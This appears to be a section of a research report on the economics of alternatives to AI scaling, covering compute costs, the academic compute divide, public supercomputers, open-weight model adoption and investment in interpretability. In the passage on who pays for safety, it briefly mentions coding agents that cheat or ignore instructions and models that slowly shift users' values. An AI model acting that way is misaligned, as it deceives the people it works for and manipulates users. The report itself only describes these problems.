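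The transformer is a more encouraging case. Even in the smallest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, it needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. A group limited to small models would still have noticed the transformer's advantage, though it would have greatly underestimated its size. In 2017, Google's researchers trained the larger of the two original transformers in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

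Small groups can also compare how fast two designs improve as models get larger, rather than how well they perform at one size. Gundlach and colleagues used models of under 30 million parameters to detect the transformer's faster improvement with size, and Guide Labs used the same approach to study its concept layer. The method needs careful tuning at every size, and the trend may not hold beyond the sizes tested.

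Barnett (2025) studied the compute needed to develop 36 training innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. This is good evidence that useful ideas can be developed with little compute. But Barnett counts innovations without weighing their importance, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a few innovations produced most of the progress.

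### Cheaper models, expensive research

If algorithmic progress is fast enough, researchers with small budgets might only have to wait. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted

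capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly saving is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. The families gave very different values of k, so the full range runs from 1× to 50×.

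Other estimates vary as widely. Epoch AI's review estimates about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16× to 60×, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Such models can learn from stronger ones through distillation, so this rate may be a better measure of how quickly others can catch up than of how little compute anyone would have needed to reach that level first.

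Ho and colleagues assume that developers get the same saving at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the yearly rates from Gundlach's work as 1.5× for small training runs and 2.5× for the largest. Over ten years, these rates compound to a 58-fold saving for a small developer and a 9,500-fold saving for a large one.

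Small developers may have more equal access to better training data than to computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. On a simple reading of the results, better data contributed most to pretraining progress. The comparison included data sets such as UltraFineWeb, which anyone can download, so a small group can benefit from filtering that someone else has paid for.

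Evidence from a leading company also seems to favour algorithms over compute. Jared Kaplan, who led the original work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the very largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

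Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because the final training run is only a small part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final runs and 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Other researchers found similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, so the pattern is not limited to rich companies.

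A final training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million on H100 chips rented at $2 to $3 an hour. Adding nine times as much for experiments brings the total to $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion. If Ho and colleagues are right, someone could train an equally good model a year later with a sixth of the final run's compute, but they would be using methods that others had already tested.

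More researchers can make up for less compute only to a limited extent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

By this formula, a group with as many researchers as a large company but a thousandth of the compute would progress 4.5% as fast. To keep up, it would need about 285 times as many researchers. The exponents are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to measure how far labour and compute can replace each other in AI research.

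### Who has the computing power

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that companies' share of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they studied had also risen, from 40% to 80% since 2019.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, although their share could grow a lot within a few years. Little of the rest is available for academic research, since it includes chips that run other companies' products.

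In a 2024 survey, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University asked 50 researchers from 35 institutions about the computing power available to them. Most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time, usually for days or weeks, and only about a tenth had access to H100s, then among the best chips. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower. The team also estimated that, with careful engineering, four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. The original training took three days on 64 GPUs, so the smaller setup would use less than half as many GPU-days.

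Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues call this inequality the compute divide. In a 2024 paper, they found that academic teams had become rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models, and that many academics now study models that companies have released. They worry that the divide affects scrutiny as well as invention, because universities that can't train large models are less able to check what companies report about them. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with Steerling-8B, because measuring how much its concept layer reduces performance would mean training a comparison model.

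### Is computing power the main obstacle?

Rebecca Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed more than 500 AI researchers about their projects and found that they were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. The exception was researchers who already used a lot of compute, who wanted more. Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidised computing could widen inequality if the groups best able to use it are those that already have enough skilled people and data.

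The survey shows that not every AI researcher needs a supercomputer, since many work on problems that a single GPU can handle. But people tend to choose projects they can carry out, so someone who gave up on training language models years ago may no longer report a lack of compute. The survey also dates from 2022, before ChatGPT drew much of the field towards large language models. For someone who wants to replace the transformer, the answers from heavy users of compute are probably the most relevant.

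### The hardware lottery

Besides money, hardware design is a barrier, because chips suit some ideas better than others. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* describes how an idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better in principle. Unsuitable hardware held back deep learning for decades. Researchers had worked out its main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to show what it could do. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained networks of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

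The transformer happened to suit the available hardware. During training it can process all the tokens in a passage at once, which uses more of a GPU's capacity than an LSTM, which has to process them in order. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's advantage in operations rather than hours, so their result does not include this benefit.

Weight-sparse transformers are at a disadvantage because GPUs gain little from their scattered zeros. A chip designed for sparse models might reduce this disadvantage, but designing one takes years and many millions of dollars, and companies have little reason to do so for a method that has worked only in small models. The method is also hard to test in larger models without such a chip. The Tiny Recursive Model largely avoids the problem because it uses standard operations and is small enough for ordinary GPUs.

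### What public computers could train

Governments have begun to offer researchers computing power for AI, though on very different scales. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot provides computing time, data and software from federal agencies and private partners, and has supported hundreds of projects. A federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025, as a step towards a permanent programme, the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run it.

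Britain and the European Union have built large public supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of the UK's AI Research Resource, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips, and the government plans to expand the programme's capacity twentyfold by 2030. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 chips. By late 2025 the EU had also selected 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. It also plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each.

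The table gives estimates of how long each machine would need for one training run if it did nothing else. The estimates assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, about 40% of an H100's maximum, and use an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4.

| Machine | Steerling-8B (7.6 × 10²²) | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | A run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| University server, 8 chips | 9 months | 200 years | 1,000 years |
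| Isambard-AI | 10 hours | 15 weeks | 17 months |
| JUPITER | 2 hours | 3½ weeks | 4 months |
| Planned EU gigafactory | half an hour | 6 days | 1 month |

Public machines are therefore large enough to test many alternatives to scale. With 1% of Isambard-AI, a research group could train the missing comparison model for Steerling-8B in about 40 days. The comparison would test whether a concept layer harms an eight-billion-parameter model, without requiring a frontier model.

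If experiments take nine times as much compute as the final training run, JUPITER would need more than three years to develop a model whose final run takes 10²⁶ operations, even if the climate scientists and physicists who also use it got no time on it. Companies have much more computing power. In October 2025, Anthropic alone announced an agreement to use up to a million of Google's AI chips.

### Will the gap close by itself?

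Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the advantage of large budgets will shrink because the scaling law has diminishing returns. Suppose the loss above its minimum falls with compute, C, as C^−0.154, the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found. If a university's model is 0.40 above the minimum, the model of a company with 1,000 times as much compute is 0.14 above it, a difference of 0.26. Once better chips and algorithms give both 10,000 times as much effective compute, the university's model is 0.10 above the minimum and the company's is 0.03 above it, a difference of about 0.06. The company could then lead by at most 0.10, even with unlimited compute.

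How soon this happens depends on how much algorithmic progress reaches small developers. Under Moore's law, hardware improves about 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms also improve 6-fold a year, the 10,000-fold improvement takes a little over four years. At the 1.5-fold rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for small training runs, it takes about 12. The finding that algorithms help large developers more therefore weakens the claim that small ones will soon catch up, although three of the same researchers support both claims.

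Models with the same loss can still differ in ability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after learning to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 while o3 scored 149. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that the scaling law describes. A university's model could therefore predict text almost as well as a company's and still be far behind on long tasks.

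## Profit, adoption and investment

A group with enough computing power to build a good alternative still has to find users or paying customers, and investors want something they can sell. Buyers like low prices, but they also pay for reliability, support and small gains in quality.

### Money already spent on large models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* names three barriers to the use of small models. The first is existing investment in large models. In 2024 companies put $57 billion into the cloud infrastructure that hosts them, ten times the estimated $5.6 billion market for access to them. Second, developers of small models test them mostly on general benchmarks, which are a poor measure of how well they do narrow jobs such as calling tools. Third, small models get less marketing and press attention.

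Servers built for large models can also run small ones, so the investment in them is less of a barrier than it seems. But cloud companies that have already paid for the chips have capacity to fill and can afford to sell access to a large model cheaply, which makes it harder for a small model to compete on price. NVIDIA, which employs most of the paper's authors, sells chips for both data centres and personal computers, so it could gain from small models without giving up its sales for large ones.

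Many software developers choose from long lists of models with prices attached, so lack of publicity can't explain much about why they don't use the cheap ones. Their choices are the best public evidence on why cheap models go unused.

### Cheaper models with fewer buyers

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 500 models through one interface. It handles roughly 1% of the market for paid access to language models. They combined its prices and usage from May to September 2025 with scores on several benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives averages weighted by usage.

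| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 79% | 21% |
| Share of revenue | 96% | 4% |
| Price (closed = 100) | 100 | 16 |
| GPQA score (closed = 100) | 100 | 90 |

Competition keeps the prices of open-weight models low, because any company with suitable servers can sell access to them. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. The average time open-weight models took to match the best closed model on GPQA also fell, from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

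Some customers paid more for a model with lower scores. The open-weight model Qwen3 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, but developers used it far more. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones.

They then estimated what buyers could save. For each week and each closed model, they looked for an open-weight model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less, and assumed that all users switched to it. In the median case, this cut spending on OpenRouter by 71%. Applying that reduction to a total market of $35.1 billion in 2025 gives savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other assumptions about savings and market size give $20 billion to $48 billion.

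Nagle and Yue see this sum as a measure of how much buyers value things other than price and benchmark scores, not as proof of waste. The calculation simplifies by assuming that the replacement needs the same number of tokens for the same job, and that prices stay the same when most of the market switches. Buyers could get part of the saving by switching to newer, cheaper closed models. Much of the $24.8 billion would also be a transfer from sellers to buyers, so it overstates the gain to the economy as a whole.

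The biggest uncertainty is whether the open-weight models could do the same work. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic received about 62% of the spending on the ten largest providers, and its Claude Sonnet models were among those replaced in the calculation. Developers use Claude mainly for programming, often in agents that work through many steps. The study's programming benchmark consists of short competition problems, which test quite different abilities. If open-weight models cannot replace Claude in coding agents, most of the estimated saving disappears.

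### Quality that benchmarks miss

Other evidence suggests that benchmarks make cheap models look closer to the best than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train towards public questions, on purpose or by accident, so private ones are probably a better guide to performance on new tasks.

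*From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical questions. The larger models scored 8.7 percentage points higher when the questions were multiple-choice and 13.4 points higher when the models had to produce their own answers. Questions about real patients don't come with a list of possible answers, so a multiple-choice test can understate how much accuracy a buyer loses by choosing the smaller model.

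A few percentage points of accuracy are worth a lot when mistakes are expensive. As in the cost example for agents, a small rise in unnoticed errors can cancel the saving from a cheaper model. A company that pays a programmer $60 an hour may not care whether a model costs ten cents or a dollar per task if the more expensive one saves five minutes of the programmer's time.

This fits how little price seems to matter on OpenRouter. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that a model that cost 10% less was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as Qwen2 7B, a small open-weight model, but was used about 9,000 times as much. These figures compare different models, so they don't show what would happen if one company cut its prices. The researchers work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, and both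 companies benefit when customers want access to many models.

### The costs of switching

Developers on OpenRouter can change models with very little new code, but they still have to check that everything works. They may have spent months adjusting prompts to one model, and a new one may respond differently to the same prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the users who adopted Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher share than among later adopters. They suggest that customers stay with the first model that solves their problem. Customers may also stay because no other model works as well, rather than because switching is difficult.

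Nagle and Yue list several other possible reasons. Customers can hold a large provider responsible when things go wrong. A manager who picks a famous supplier is less likely to be blamed for a failure. Some organisations wrongly believe that using an open-weight model exposes their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model running on their own servers sends data to China. Better information could correct these beliefs, but it would not fix weak performance or missing support. Nagle and Yue could not measure how much each reason contributes.

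### Open-weight does not mean small

Open-weight models can be very large. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes. An eight-billion-parameter model compressed the same way takes up four gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

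We therefore can't tell from data on open-weight models alone whether people want small ones. Aubakirova and colleagues split the open-weight models on OpenRouter by size and found that those under 15 billion parameters lost share over the year to November 2025, while models of 15 to 70 billion and larger ones gained. The middle group hardly existed before a 32-billion-parameter programming model from the Qwen family came out in November 2024.

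This is evidence against a rapid move to small models, but it misses two kinds of use. People often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count them, so total use of small models may have grown. Closed companies also meet part of the demand for cheap models with their own, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but don't publish their size. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.15 per million tokens and was among the most used models on OpenRouter.

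### The market in 2026

Open-weight models have since gained a lot of ground, reaching 69.1% of tokens in a later snapshot of OpenRouter reported in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. If they still cost about a sixth as much per token as closed models, that would be roughly a quarter of spending, up from 4% in 2025. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, and OpenRouter's customers switch models more readily than most. Still, a change this large in about a year makes it hard to attribute the earlier pattern to permanent habits.

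Large American companies are adopting such models too. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for customer service, programming and stocktaking, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches their price and performance. Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the committees admit that much of the use is hard to track.

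The report treats this adoption as a security risk and recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such rules would give some buyers a new reason to avoid the cheapest models, even if they perform well.

Recent estimates put open-weight models about three to six months behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, based on its index of capabilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. By this measure, on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

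Kimi is another reason to read such figures with care, because its rank depends on the benchmark. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on a widely used benchmark index. But 问舟 reports that Kimi came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how users respond during real tasks. Kimi is also no longer especially cheap. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

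Low prices may not last, because somebody has to pay for training. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the developer. Companies that give models away must be counting on later gains. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese developers bear heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It also accuses major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect outputs from American models for training. If that is right, closed-model companies are paying for part of their cheaper rivals' progress, as Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*.

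### Who pays for explanations and safety?

Interpretable models are harder to sell than cheap ones because fewer buyers need interpretability. Some need it to meet legal requirements. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. In Austria, a mobile-phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how the check had used their data, and that a complicated formula was not enough.

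For these buyers, an explanation can prevent a fine or a lawsuit. But lenders mostly work with tables of figures, and simple, readable models like those Rudin recommends can already handle these at almost no cost. An interpretable language model is more useful where a decision depends on text, such as medical notes. Even there, a patient or a judge would want the reason for a conclusion, which Steerling-8B's concepts don't provide.

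Much of the benefit of safety research goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a new training method would cost a company $100 million and prevent $500 million of harm. If $60 million of that harm would have fallen on the company, through lost customers and lawsuits, the company loses $40 million by developing the method, although society as a whole gains $400 million. Publishing the method helps everyone but also lets competitors use it for free. Stricter liability would make the company bear more of the harm and could make the same investment profitable.

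Companies pay for alignment work when it improves the product. Training from human feedback grew partly out of alignment research, and it turned base models into assistants that people were willing to buy. Customers also notice when a coding agent cheats or ignores instructions, but they are much less likely to notice a model slowly shifting their values, the problem Carroll and colleagues describe. A company might even profit from this shift if users come to like whatever the model gives them.

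Governments and charities fund some of the work that companies have little reason to do. The foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, including Anthropic, started a £15 million fund for alignment research.

### Where investors have put their money

Several young companies have raised money for alternatives to scale, or for work close to them.

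| Company | Approach | Funding rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Guide Labs | interpretability by design | about $9 million, November 2024 |
| Liquid AI | small models with new architectures | $250 million, December 2024 |
| Isomorphic Labs | specialised models for drug design, building on AlphaFold | $600 million, March 2025 |
| Goodfire | mainly post-hoc interpretability | $50 million, April 2025; $150 million, February 2026 |
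| Adaption Labs | models that keep adapting after training | $50 million, February 2026 |

Sara Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs, so she now has a financial interest in her criticism of scaling. The chipmaker AMD led the investment in Liquid AI.

These rounds add up to about $1.1 billion. Anthropic alone raised $30 billion in February 2026, about 27 times as much. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for spending on AI infrastructure in 2025. Anthropic needs more money because it has to serve a huge number of customers, and a start-up with ten researchers could not use $30 billion. But funding is also uneven among the alternatives. Goodfire, which mostly studies models that others have trained, raised over 20 times as much as Guide Labs, which builds interpretable ones. An investor can expect a tool for existing models to find customers sooner than a new model that performs worse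 than its rivals.

Counting start-ups also leaves out research inside large technology companies. Of the eight lines of work examined here, only Steerling-8B and Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment came from outside such companies. IBM researchers worked on SELF-ALIGN, for example, and Meta researchers worked on self-rewarding training.

The market therefore does fund alternatives to scale, but in small amounts, and more generously where customers already exist, as in drug design and cheap language models. Interpretability by design and dynamic value alignment get much less, and the shortage is most obvious when a promising idea needs a larger test. Steerling-8B, for example, lacks a comparison model. Any large AI company could afford to train one, but a company that doesn't plan to sell interpretable models has little to gain from the comparison.
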